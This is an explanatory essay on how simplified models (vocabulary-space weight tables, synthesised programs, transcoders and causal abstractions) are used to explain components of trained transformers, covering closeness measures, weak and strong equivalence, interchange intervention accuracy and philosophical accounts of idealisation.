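# Approximation and equivalence when simplified models are used to explain parts of trained transformers

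## What is a simplified model of a transformer component?

Almost all large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. Given some text, a transformer computes a probability for every possible next word through a long sequence of matrix multiplications with a few simple nonlinear steps in between. The numbers in those matrices are its weights. During training, an optimisation procedure called gradient descent repeatedly adjusts all the weights slightly to improve the predictions on the training text. No engineer chooses the weights one by one, so when training ends nobody knows what a particular matrix is for.

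Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to find out what the parts of a trained transformer do. Often they pick one component, such as an attention head, a weight matrix or a layer, and explain it with a simplified model, which is a simpler substitute that they derive, write or train themselves. The substitute almost never matches the component exactly. Judging how much the difference matters requires some knowledge of the transformer's parts and of how people measure closeness.

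### The parts of a transformer

Text enters the network as tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model that many experiments still use because it is small, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. An embedding matrix assigns each token a vector, which is 768 numbers long in the smallest GPT-2. An unembedding matrix turns the final vector into one score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

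In between, every layer adds its output to a running vector at each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this running vector the residual stream. After layer $\ell$ it is simply a sum:

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the token's embedding, and the other terms are the outputs of the attention and MLP layers so far. Because the stream is a sum, a researcher can replace one component's term with a simplified model's output and run the rest of the network as before.

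Attention heads move information between positions. For each position $i$, a head computes a score for every position $j$ up to and including $i$, and a softmax turns the scores into weights that sum to one, the attention pattern $A$. The head then adds a weighted sum to the stream:

$$\text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, W_{OV}\, x_j, \qquad A_{ij} \propto \exp\left(x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j\right)$$

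The query-key matrix $W_{QK}$ determines which positions an attention head attends to (up to a constant scaling of the scores), and the output-value matrix $W_{OV}$ determines what it writes to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues point out that these two functions can be separated. If one records the attention pattern and holds it fixed, the rest of the head is a linear function, which is relatively easy to study. Each matrix is also the product of two thin matrices whose shared inner dimension is often only 64 or 128, so a single head works in a small subspace of the stream.

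An MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layer works on each position separately. It multiplies the position's vector by one matrix, applies a nonlinear function to every entry of the result, and multiplies by a second matrix. The entries between the two multiplications are the layer's neurons, and there are typically four times as many of them as the stream has dimensions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mostly routing and combining information across positions, while MLP layers transform it and often retrieve facts. Newer models vary the details, for instance by using gated MLPs that multiply two projections together, but their layers still add their outputs to the stream.

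This textbook picture already contains an approximation, because most analyses leave out layer normalisation, which rescales the vector before each component. Barez and colleagues justify the omission by noting that, for any fixed input, most of the operation can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Only a single scaling factor remains, and it changes from input to input.

### Reading a weight matrix through the embeddings

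A single entry of $W_{OV}$ has no meaning by itself, because rotating the whole residual stream and adjusting every matrix that touches it would change the entries without changing the network's behaviour. Multiplying by the embedding matrix $W_E$ and the unembedding matrix $W_U$ removes the arbitrary coordinates. The product $W_U W_{OV} W_E$ has one column for every token the head might attend to and one row for every token it might promote. Each entry is the amount by which attending to the column's token raises the logit of the row's token. Similarly, multiplying the query-key matrix by the embeddings on both sides, $W_E^\top W_{QK} W_E$, gives a table of which tokens attend to which.

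Why a readable table should come out is easiest to see in an idealised case. Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023), in *Birth of a Transformer*, treat a weight matrix as an associative memory, a sum of terms $\alpha\, v u^\top$ that each link an input vector $u$ to an output vector $v$ with strength $\alpha$. Suppose a matrix links France to Paris and Egypt to Cairo, both with strength 5, and that the embeddings are random vectors of length one in 768 dimensions. Two such vectors are nearly perpendicular, with an overlap of roughly $1/\sqrt{768}$, or 0.04. Multiplying out then gives approximately this:

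| | head looks at "France" | head looks at "Egypt" |
|---|---|---|
| effect on "Paris" | 5 | 0.2 |
| effect on "Cairo" | 0.2 | 5 |

The small entries are noise from the imperfect right angles, and their sign is random.

In a real model the table has 50,000 rows and 50,000 columns, or 2.5 billion entries, so people search it rather than read it. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, scored heads on 20 relations, such as country to capital, by counting how often the right answer was among the highest entries for its source token. They then compared these scores with the heads' outputs on actual prompts. In Llama-3.1 8B, the correlation across heads was 0.85 for country to capital. For word to last letter, it was 0.67 when the head could attend only to the word itself and 0.36 when it could also attend to the surrounding text.

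That drop is unsurprising, since the table assumes that a head receives bare token embeddings, while deeper in the network the stream also holds everything the earlier layers have added. Analysts adjust for this in various ways. For GPT-2 small, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, pass the embeddings through the first MLP layer before they build the table. Translating a matrix fully into vocabulary terms also requires an inverse of the embedding matrix. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022), in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space*, use the transpose instead, because with the exact inverse, a list of top tokens short enough for a person to read represented the vector badly.

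Still, such tables can explain behaviour that seems senseless from a model's outputs alone. Elhage and colleagues found one-layer models that raised the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". One head had learned both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Which words the head promotes depends only on the earlier word it attends to, so it had to promote both "mind" and "bay" after "in" and after "at".

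### Four kinds of simplified model

Some researchers derive weights from theory. In *How Do Transformers Learn to Associate Tokens*, Im, Oh and colleagues (2026) use corpus statistics, such as how often one word follows another, to calculate what the weight matrices should contain early in training.

Some simplified models are algorithms, traditionally written by hand. In *Explaining Attention with Program Synthesis*, Hayes, Li and Andreas (2026) had a language model write short Python programs that take in a sentence and return a given head's attention pattern. The proposal that some transformers run gradient descent on the examples in their prompt also uses an algorithm as the simplified model.

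A different approach starts from the trained component and removes all but one of its functions. McDougall and colleagues did this with a GPT-2 attention head that lowers the probability of repeating a word from earlier in the text, a behavior they call copy suppression.

Finally, one can train a replacement network to imitate the component. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) trained a transcoder to reproduce the outputs of all the MLP layers in an 18-layer model. In a transcoder, only a few of the many units, called "features", are active at a time.

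These simplified models differ a good deal in how much they take from the component they are meant to explain. A formula in corpus statistics can be fixed before anyone looks at the trained weights. A program is chosen for a head by how well it fits. Hayes and colleagues found that for 95.8 percent of GPT-2's heads, a program written for another head matched better than the one written for that head. The stripped-down head still uses its trained weights, and the largest transcoder for the 18-layer model has 10 million features, all adjusted to match the original. The same score is therefore weaker evidence for a transcoder than for a formula written in advance.

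### Measuring closeness

Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors, regardless of length. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths, so it is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. For (3, 4) and (1, 0), it is 3/(5 × 1) = 0.6. The same formula works for two matrices if the entries of each are first listed as a vector, in the same order.

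The number flatters. Let (3, 4) be the component and (1, 0) the simplified model, and allow the model any rescaling. The best choice is to multiply by 3, which gives (3, 0) and leaves an error of (0, 4). Of the component's squared length of 25, the model has captured 9, or 36 percent, which is 0.6 squared. By Pythagoras this holds for any vectors $a$ and $b$:

$$\min_c \|a - c\,b\|^2 = \|a\|^2\,(1 - \cos^2\theta)$$

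A cosine of 0.7 corresponds to capturing 49 percent of the squared length, so the part left out is slightly longer than the part captured. Capturing 90 percent requires a cosine of about 0.95.

A cosine similarity of 0.7 is strong evidence that two directions are related, but poor evidence that one could replace the other. Two random directions in a 2,500-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) count a transcoder feature as matching a neuron when both its input and output weights have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the neuron's, because a distinct cluster of features lies above that threshold.

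Explained variance over a set of inputs is one minus the ratio of the simplified model's squared error to the squared error of always predicting the component's average output. Suppose a component outputs 2, 4 and 6 on three inputs, and the simplified model predicts 3, 4 and 5. The squared errors add up to 2, compared with 8 for predicting 4 every time, so the explained variance is 1 − 2/8 = 0.75. The cosine between the two lists is 0.98. Predicting 4 for every input gives an explained variance of zero but a cosine of 0.93, so cosines can be misleading when outputs have a large constant part. Explained variance also accounts for errors of scale. Predictions of 4, 8 and 12 have a cosine of 1 but an explained variance of −6.

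Both measures apply to the component alone. To measure how a substitution affects the whole network, researchers compare the original and altered networks' probability distributions over the next token, usually with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\sum p \log (p/q)$, where $p$ comes from the original network and $q$ from the altered one. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.5 each and the altered network gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.51 with natural logarithms. Swapping $p$ and $q$ gives 0.37, so the order matters. The divergence is infinite if the altered network gives zero probability to a token that has nonzero probability in the original.

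Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences, 0.4 in the same example. It equals the share of probability that must be moved to turn one distribution into the other. It never exceeds 1, so it is convenient for attention patterns, where a program may well put exactly zero on some tokens. Hayes and colleagues report a related overlap score, the sum of the smaller entries of two patterns divided by the sum of the larger ones. When all rows sum to one, that score is $(1 - T)/(1 + T)$, where $T$ is the average total variation distance. Their best median overlap, 70 percent, then means that about 18 percent of the attention is on the wrong tokens.

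A simplified model's scores on a component can differ from its scores on the whole network. *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (2026) reports transcoders for the image model CLIP with an average cosine of 0.973 and an explained variance of 0.922. With all twelve MLP layers replaced at once, the network still picked the same top label 90.2 percent of the time, and its accuracy fell only from 74.3 to 72.9 percent. Shabalin and Piotrowski found two kinds of simplified model whose ranking depends on the measure. In Gemma 3 4B, an open model from Google, they kept only the most active neurons in an MLP layer and trained one linear map to correct the output. This crude model had a lower KL divergence than transcoders but a much worse explained variance. They conclude that part of what transcoders capture does not affect the model's behaviour. That may be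 right, although they treat next-token predictions on the test text as all the behaviour that counts.

How closely a simplified model appears to match the original depends as much on the choice of inputs as on the choice of measure. The largest transcoder of Ameisen and colleagues led to the same top token as the original model on about half of their prompts, which deliberately excluded easy ones where the original was more than 80 percent confident. They also build a separate version for each prompt, which adds back the transcoder's errors. Its output on that prompt matches the original's exactly, but they warn that the two may still work by different mechanisms. Most simplified models don't match the original exactly even on one prompt, which leaves the question of what their partial success shows.

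## What is equivalence, and what does approximation give up?

A simplified model can be equivalent to a component in several respects. It may give the same outputs on the inputs someone tested, or on all possible inputs. It may have the same weights, apart from differences that don't change the function. Or overwriting its internal values may have the same effects as overwriting the component's. An approximation falls short in at least one of these respects, and what it gives up depends on which.

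### Same outputs and same weights

Agreement on a dataset is the weakest grade of equivalence. Buller, in *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm*, discusses the philosopher Owen Flanagan's example of a computer that returns 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 for the inputs 1 to 5. An observer who stopped there would conclude that it returns its input. But it returns 126 for the input 6, because its rule is $(n-1)(n-2)(n-3)(n-4)(n-5)+n$ and the product is zero only for the inputs 1 to 5.

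Agreement on every input excludes such surprises, but testing can seldom establish it. GPT-2's vocabulary already allows 2.5 billion different prompts of two tokens.

Comparing weights entry by entry would be too strict, because models with different weights can compute the same function. Besides rotating the residual stream, one can reorder an MLP layer's neurons, as long as both matrices change together. In an attention head, $W_{OV}$ is the product $W_O W_V$, so replacing $W_O$ with $W_O R^{-1}$ and $W_V$ with $R W_V$ leaves it unchanged for any invertible matrix $R$. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, note that one can even add an internal variable that never affects the output. A fair comparison has to undo such changes or use quantities they don't affect, such as the table $W_U W_{OV} W_E$.

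If two networks have the same weights up to these symmetries, they give the same output on every input. The converse is false, because two networks can compute the same function in unrelated ways. Comparing weights also only makes sense when the simplified model has weights of a matching shape. A formula for $W_{OV}$ provides them, but a Python program that predicts an attention pattern doesn't.

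### Weak and strong equivalence

Cognitive scientists met this problem earlier, when they used computer programs as theories of human thought. Jerry Fodor distinguished weak from strong simulation in *Psychological Explanation* (1968), and Rosenberg and Mackintosh continued the discussion in *Strong, Weak, and Functional Equivalence in Machine Simulation* (1974). Pylyshyn, in *Rules and Representations* (1988), calls two theories weakly equivalent if they specify different mechanisms that produce the same input-output behaviour. Suppose two theories correctly predict how long people take to respond, but one calculates the time from an equation, while in the other the time reflects the number of steps in the process. Pylyshyn expects psychologists to prefer the second, although the predictions are identical.

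Strong equivalence, as Buller defines it, also requires each intermediate state of one procedure to correspond to exactly one state of the other, with the corresponding states in the same order. A computer that finishes Flanagan's calculation by adding $2n - n$ is only weakly equivalent to one that adds $n$. Flanagan would accept either procedure as an explanation of the computer. Buller objects that the two are incompatible descriptions of the states it passes through. Either procedure works for predicting outputs, but Buller is right if the explanation is supposed to describe the process.

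Anyone who proposes a simplified model also chooses how much of the underlying process it is meant to describe. Pylyshyn imagines a theory with 40 rules. Its author may claim only that the rules together fit a person's behaviour, or that each rule corresponds to something inside the person. Under the stronger claim, 30 rules with the same consequences would be a different theory. The same choice arises for simplified models of transformers. Nobody supposes that a GPT-2 head contains a Python loop, so anyone who explains one with a program must mean that only some of the program's variables correspond to something in the head.

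Psychologists have to judge such claims by indirect evidence. Buller describes a 1966 experiment by Sternberg in which people saw a list of one to six digits and then said whether a given digit had been on it. Their reaction times rose with the length of the list but did not depend on the digit's position. Apparently people searched the whole list even after they had found the digit, so a theorist who assumed the most efficient algorithm would have been wrong. Researchers can test a transformer more directly, by overwriting an intermediate value and observing the effect.

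### Swapping internal values

Suppose a network adds three numbers and stores an intermediate sum. It might compute $(a+b)+c$ or $a+(b+c)$. These agree on every input, so no test of outputs can distinguish them, but an interchange intervention can. The intervention runs the network on a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 7), then runs the base again with the intermediate sum replaced by its value from the source. If that sum is $a+b$, the replacement value is 9, and adding the base's 3 gives 12. If it is $b+c$, the replacement value is 12, and adding the base's 1 gives 13.

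| program | base (1, 2, 3), no swap | source (4, 5, 7) | source (4, 5, 6) | source (4, 6, 9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(a+b)+c$ | 6 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| $a+(b+c)$ | 6 | 13 | 12 | 16 |
| $(a+c)+b$ | 6 | 13 | 12 | 15 |

A result of 13 with the source (4, 5, 7) would still leave two candidates, because $(a+c)+b$ also gives 13. With the source (4, 5, 6), all three programs give 12, because each number is 3 more than in the base. Of these sources, only (4, 6, 9) gives a different result for each program.

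The theory of causal abstraction makes this kind of comparison general. A causal model is a set of variables with a rule for computing each variable from others. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its activations, and a short program is one too. An intervention fixes some variables and lets the rules determine the rest. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, call a high-level model $H$ an abstraction of a network $L$ if the following holds for every input $x$ and every intervention $I \leftarrow i$:

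$$\tau\left(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right) = H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)$$

The function $\tau$ translates states of the network into states of the high-level model. Intervening on the network and then translating the result must give the same high-level state as translating the input and the intervention first and then running the high-level model. This definition is relative to an alignment, which specifies which activations stand for each high-level variable.

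A tiny network in the same paper shows how much depends on the alignment. It takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should output "true" only if both are 1. Its hidden values are $h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2$ and $h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$, and it outputs "true" if their sum exceeds 1.8. The sum is 1.88 for the input (1, 1) and below 1.8 for every other input, so the network is always correct. One possible alignment treats $h_1$ as the first input and $h_2$ as the second. Under this alignment, replacing the first variable in the base (0, 1) with its value from the source (1, 1) should produce "true". But the swap combines $h_1 = 0.60$ from the source with $h_2 = 0.94$ from the base, and their sum is only 1.54, so the network outputs "false".

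The hidden layer is the input rotated by 20 degrees. If the researcher rotates the hidden values back before each swap and forward again afterwards, every swap gives the predicted result. Rotating a linear layer and compensating in the next one also preserves a network's function. A failed swap may therefore mean only that the researcher chose the wrong axes.

Geiger and colleagues used gradient descent to find a good rotation. They trained a network to judge whether two pairs of objects are alike, meaning that the objects match in both pairs or in neither. With a learned rotation, the result of every swap agreed with a program that first checks each pair and then compares the two answers. The best alignment from a search over groups of individual neurons reached only 60 percent agreement. These scores are for the swaps used to train the rotation.

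A description can score perfectly and still be too coarse. In the language model BERT, Geiger and colleagues found a perfect match for a variable that records whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal". A further search split the matched representation almost perfectly into two parts that recorded which words were present, so the apparent relation was a pair of word identities. In the network for pairs of objects, a similar split did no better than chance.

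### Bounding the worst error

Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern (2019), in *Approximate Causal Abstraction*, replace the equals sign in the definition with a distance. They take the largest disagreement between the two routes over all inputs and all allowed interventions:

$$d_\tau(L,H) = \max_{x,\; I \leftarrow i}\; d\left(\tau\left(L_{I \leftarrow i}(x)\right),\; H_{\tau(I \leftarrow i)}\left(\tau(x)\right)\right)$$

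If this is at most $\alpha$, then $H$ is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of $L$. The full definition also picks the most favourable translation of the inputs. The abstraction is exact when $\alpha = 0$. The definition covers only allowed interventions because some interventions, such as changing half of the neurons that make up one variable, have no high-level counterpart.

Beckers and colleagues let the researcher choose the distance $d$. In their example, someone who doesn't care about a variable gives it zero weight, so errors in that variable don't count toward the total. For a transformer, a distance that only compares top tokens would likewise ignore every change in the other probabilities.

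Explanations often involve more than one step, so it matters how errors add up. Suppose a model $H$ abstracts the network exactly, and $H$ is then simplified to $H'$, which differs from $H$ by at most $\alpha$. Then $H'$ is an $\alpha$-approximate abstraction of the network (Beckers and colleagues, Proposition 5.1). The bound stays at $\alpha$ because error is measured between high-level states in both the simplification and the final comparison.

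In the opposite order, someone first replaces the trained network $L'$ with a simpler network $L$ that has the same variables and errs by at most $\alpha$, and then finds an exact abstraction $H$ of $L$. By Proposition 5.2, $H$ is a $k\alpha$-approximate abstraction of the original, where

$$k = \max \frac{d_H\left(\tau(L'),\, \tau(L)\right)}{d_L\left(L',\, L\right)}$$

and the maximum again runs over inputs and interventions. The factor $k$ measures how much the translation magnifies a small difference between the networks. Suppose a component's output lies between 0 and 1, and the high-level variable is true if it exceeds 0.5. A substitute that is never off by more than 0.02 sounds excellent. But if the component gives 0.51 on some input and the substitute 0.49, the high-level values are true and false, a distance of 1. Then $k$ is at least 50 and the bound $k\alpha$ is at least 1, which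 guarantees nothing. If the high-level variable were the average of a hundred neurons, and one measured low-level error by the worst neuron, $k$ could not exceed 1.

Each proposition combines one approximation with one exact abstraction. If the error is $\beta$ between the networks and $\alpha$ between the high-level models, the total error is at most $\alpha + k\beta$ by the triangle inequality. This is roughly the situation when someone trains a transcoder and then describes its behaviour in a few rules, at least for the variables that the transcoder and the original network share. We can infer little about the rules' accuracy from a small $\beta$ alone, because that accuracy depends heavily on how the rules turn continuous activations into categories.

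Beckers and colleagues also ask whether one can always split an approximate abstraction into two such steps. If each high-level variable corresponds to its own separate group of low-level variables, an approximate explanation of one network is always an exact explanation of some other network with the same variables but different equations. Changing the high-level equations instead cannot always make the match exact. In one of their examples this is impossible because two variables would each have to determine the other.

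### What an average can hide

A worst-case bound is often stricter than necessary. Beckers and colleagues give the example of setting a room to an average of 70°F. A worst-case bound has to cover superheating one corner and freezing the rest, even though no heater works that way. They therefore also define measures that average the error over inputs, or over the ways someone might carry out an intervention.

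*Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) separates the choice of how to combine errors over interventions from the choice of how to combine them over the conditions in which the system runs. Its method averages over interventions but takes the worst case over all input distributions within a set distance of the observed data. This protects against a moderate shift in the data, but the simplified model can still be badly wrong under a rare intervention.

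Research on neural networks mostly uses a simple average called interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA. With $n$ inputs and one swapped variable, it is

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{b}\sum_{s} \mathbf{1}\left[\tau\left(L_{b \leftarrow s}\right) = H_{b \leftarrow s}\right]$$

Here $L_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the network's output on base $b$ with the internal value taken from source $s$, and $H_{b \leftarrow s}$ is the high-level model's prediction for the same swap. The bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise.

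An interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 90 percent can mean that failures are rare and scattered, or that the explanation is always wrong for one type of input. For example, the score is 90 percent if a tenth of the base sentences contain a negation and the swap fails for exactly those.

The results of many swaps are also too easy to predict. Suppose the high-level model correctly predicts no change in the output for 80 percent of the pairs. Swapping an irrelevant part of the network would match all of these predictions too. If the explanation is correct for only half of the remaining pairs, its overall accuracy is again 90 percent.

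The number of possible outputs also affects IIA. Suppose a network computes $(a+b)+c$, but the proposed explanation has $b+c$ as the intermediate sum. For random digits from 0 to 9, this wrong explanation has an IIA of 6.7 percent if the output is the exact total, but 61 percent if the output is only whether the total is at least 14. An IIA is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what a wrong explanation would score on the same task.

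A worst-case bound does not show how often failures occur. If outputs are either right or wrong, one failure in a million swaps gives the maximum distance of 1, the same as a million failures. Beckers and colleagues also define a compromise, the probability that the error exceeds a chosen size. A sample is enough to estimate an average, but a bound that covers every input normally requires a mathematical proof.

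*Causal Abstraction* (2023) presents IIA as a way to quantify approximate abstraction, and *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) states that the abstraction is exact when IIA is 100 percent. This is true only for the interchange interventions used to compute the score. Those interventions use only values that some input produces, whereas Geiger and colleagues' definition covers every intervention, including those that set values no input ever produces. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory does not specify which interventions to evaluate. Values that never occur may be unimportant for explaining normal behaviour, but the choice of interventions should be explicit.

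### When two explanations are the same

Researchers may also want to know whether two networks have the same explanation, for example to study the smaller one. Comparing written explanations directly is difficult because several algorithms can fit the same circuit (the part of a network that performs a given task), and several circuits can fit the same algorithm. Sun and Toneva compare sets of networks instead. An implementation of an explanation is any set of internal functions, within a fixed architecture, that the explanation describes to within a given error. Two explanations are equivalent if they have the same implementations.

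For approximate equivalence they use another worst-case measure, the Hausdorff distance between the two sets of implementations. This is the largest distance from any implementation of either explanation to the nearest implementation of the other.

The definition can be more or less strict, depending on how much an explanation specifies. If the explanation is the full circuit and only one alignment is permitted, it has a single implementation. If it specifies only which output follows from which input, and any alignment is permitted, then every circuit that produces those outputs is an implementation, and the definition requires only weak equivalence.

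Nobody can list all the implementations, so Sun and Toneva's test samples them. They create variants of each network by altering components outside its circuit, which should leave the explanation unchanged. Then they check whether a network's internal representations are closer to its own variant's or to the other network's. They measure closeness by how well a linear map can turn one set of representations into the other. If the two networks have the same explanation, the variant should be closer only about half the time, which gives a score, called congruity, near 1. If the variant is always closer, the score is 0.

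They first tested this on transformers whose algorithms they knew. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a permutation of 1 to 10, four based on sorting and two on counting. They turned each into a transformer and generated 100 variants of it, all at least 96 percent accurate. Congruity was high between variants of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 between different sorting algorithms, and averaged 0.01 between sorting and counting algorithms. The test clearly separates sorting from counting, but an intermediate score is hard to interpret because the four sorting algorithms count as different explanations.

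For trained models, Sun and Toneva used sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Earlier researchers had found one circuit for this task in two GPT-2 models and a different one in the Pythia family. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. Two of the smaller Pythia models were more similar to GPT-2 than expected, and Sun and Toneva aren't sure why.

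They also compared GPT-2's ordinary next-token prediction with its circuit for naming parts of speech. Congruity was 0.48 over all tokens and higher for closing brackets and for punctuation that ends a sentence, where grammar plausibly matters most. There is no independent account of this mechanism to check the result against.

Sun and Toneva prove that similar representations imply similar explanations, within a tolerance that includes how much each explanation's implementations vary. Implementations of a vague explanation vary widely, so the guarantee is weak. The method can spare researchers from writing down the algorithm, but they still have to find the circuit that implements it, because the method requires knowing which components lie outside that circuit.

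## Why can a model known to be inexact still explain?

*Idealization and Many Aims* (Potochnik) gives the example of a can of hairspray left in a hot car. The pressure inside rises with the temperature, and the ideal gas law, $pV = nRT$, explains why. The law assumes that a gas consists of points that exert no forces on one another, although its users know that molecules have a size and attract each other. Philosophers call such a deliberate distortion an idealisation. They mostly agree that science depends on idealisations, but disagree about why these do no harm. *Three Kinds of Idealization* (Weisberg, 2007) found little convergence in thirty years of literature. The disagreement matters for explaining transformers, because a simplification that passes one philosopher's test can fail another's.

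### Leaving out layer normalisation

What researchers ignore when they leave out layer normalisation is its scaling factor, a division of the vector $x_j$ at each position by a number $\sigma_j$ that is proportional to the vector's length. With this factor included, the head's scores and output are

$$\text{score}_{ij} = \frac{x_i^\top W_{QK}\, x_j}{\sigma_i\,\sigma_j}, \qquad \text{output}_i = \sum_{j \le i} A_{ij}\, \frac{W_{OV}\, x_j}{\sigma_j}$$

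Ignoring layer normalisation means giving every $\sigma$ the same constant value, when in fact they vary with the text.

Box (1979), in *Robustness in the Strategy of Scientific Model Building*, is the source of the saying that all models are wrong but some are useful. He also gave a formula for the error $\varepsilon$ that a wrong assumption passes on to a result:

$$\varepsilon \approx (\beta - \beta_0)\,\gamma$$

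Here $\beta_0$ is the assumed value of a quantity, $\beta$ is its true value, and $\gamma$ is the rate at which the result changes with that quantity. A large gap between $\beta_0$ and $\beta$ can affect the result less than a small gap does if $\gamma$ is much smaller in the first case.

Suppose we want to know the order of the tokens that a head promotes when it attends to "France". Dividing by $\sigma_j$ scales every entry in that column of the table equally, so the order stays the same. In Box's terms, $\gamma$ is zero, and omitting the division is harmless however much $\sigma$ varies.

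The attention pattern is more sensitive. Suppose the simplified model gives two positions scores of 4 and 3, so the first receives 73 percent of the attention. If $\sigma$ at the first position is 25 percent larger than assumed, the true score there is 3.2 and the share is only 55 percent. With scores of 10 and 3, the same error shifts the first score by 2 instead of 0.8, but the share drops only from 99.9 to 99.3 percent. For two positions, $\gamma$ equals $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the first position's share, so an error in the score changes the share most when the attention is evenly divided.

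Box worried most about wrong assumptions that the usual checks don't reveal. One of his examples is Bartlett's test, which compares the variances of several groups. It can give seriously wrong answers when the data depart from a normal distribution by too little for anyone to notice. Cosine similarity has a similar limitation as a check here, since it can't detect a missing scale factor in a single output vector.

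### What makes a falsehood harmless

Some idealisations are harmless because they are temporary. In what Weisberg calls Galilean idealisation, scientists distort a system to make the mathematics manageable and expect to remove the distortion later. Simplifications of layer normalisation are easy to remove, since anyone can record the values of $\sigma$ while the network runs and put them back. Physicists can seldom remove an idealisation so easily. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that physicists don't need to reverse an idealisation completely to justify it, and that philosophers have set the standard too high. An interpretability researcher can reverse any single simplification, but reversing all of them only restores the original network, which nobody understood.

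Minimalist idealisation, Weisberg's second kind, is meant to be permanent. The model keeps only the factors that make a difference to the behaviour being explained. Elgin (2022), in *Models as Felicitous Falsehoods*, credits a similar view to the philosopher Michael Strevens. Gas molecules aren't spheres, for example, but their real shape makes no difference to how pressure depends on volume. Elgin thinks that leaving out such details can even improve an explanation. Physicists can make the gas law as precise as they like by adding terms for the forces between molecules, but at low pressure the extra terms obscure how little these forces matter.

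One could object that only what the simple law gets right explains anything, and that its false assumptions merely save effort. This objection changes little about how to judge a model, because on either view only some of the model's features are supposed to be true of its target. Elgin says that a model exemplifies those features, much as a paint sample shows a colour but not the size of the wall. A table that ignores layer normalisation exemplifies the order in which a head promotes tokens, but not how much it promotes each one.

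Calling such a table "approximately right" would leave unclear how it is wrong. Elgin points out that an approximation may be slightly off in every case, accurate except for a few outliers, or accurate only in the cases people care about. It may even be wrong about every individual but right about the total, as in economic models where the irrationalities of individual buyers cancel out.

Useful falsehoods also don't combine as truths do. Elgin (2020) notes in *Replies* that physicists sometimes treat the nucleus of an atom as a liquid drop and sometimes as a rigid shell, but never as both at once. The head's table has the same problem. Suppose a head attends equally to "France" and "Italy", and the table lists "France" as raising "Paris" by 5 and "Italy" as raising "Rome" by 4. Half of each is 2.5 and 2, so the table predicts a larger increase for "Paris". But if $\sigma$ is 50 percent larger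 at "France" than the table assumes, the real increases are about 1.7 and 2, and "Rome" gets the larger one. The combined prediction is wrong even though each column lists its tokens in the right order.

In Weisberg's remaining kind of idealisation, multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models and use each for the questions it suits. For example, one could use a table that ignores $\sigma$ to describe what a head writes, and a model that includes $\sigma$ to describe where the head attends.

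Potochnik argues that a false assumption is acceptable if its divergence from the truth is insignificant, given its role in the model and the model's purpose. For example, biologists often assume an infinite population, which removes genetic drift, the random change in how common a gene is. This makes the model suitable for studying natural selection but not drift. Unlike Strevens, Potochnik allows the assumption even when drift did affect the outcome, provided it did not swamp selection. The biologist wants to understand a causal pattern, a regularity with a limited scope and some exceptions, and other causes may be at work alongside it.

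For an attention head, the counterpart of studying drift would be an ablation experiment. Suppose the head's output has length 3 and the rest of the residual stream has length 4, and the two are perpendicular, so the whole stream has length 5. Removing the head reduces the length to 4. Layer normalisation then divides by a number four fifths as large, which makes the rest of the stream 25 percent larger. A researcher who ignores layer normalisation would attribute the effect of this growth to the missing head.

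Many of these defences split a model into accurate parts and harmless distortions. Rice (2019), in *Models Don't Decompose That Way*, argues that this strategy requires assumptions that models often don't meet. The split works for a single column of the head's table, where the error is one common factor, but it fails for the attention pattern because the softmax makes the shares sum to one, so a wrong $\sigma$ at one position changes the attention on all the others.

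### Can an unfaithful explanation be right?

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that explanations of black-box models "must be wrong", and that people should stop using such models for high-stakes decisions. She reasoned that an explanation that agreed with the original model everywhere could replace it, and that one that disagrees anywhere is wrong there. Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, replies that science has never required strict fidelity to the truth, so falsehood alone can't be the problem.

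Rudin's argument is too broad as a general objection to simplified models, since it would also rule out the gas law. It is much stronger when someone has to rely on an explanation of one particular decision. If a simplified model disagrees with a bank's system for a tenth of loan applicants, a rejected applicant needs to know whether they are in that tenth, and they can't learn this from the overall agreement rate.

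Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019), in *Explaining Explanations in AI*, regard most explanations of machine-learning systems as scientific models, reliable within some domain and misleading outside it. Experts can use such models well, as engineers use Newtonian physics, because they know where the models fail. A lay person who is given the same model as "the explanation" usually doesn't know its limits.

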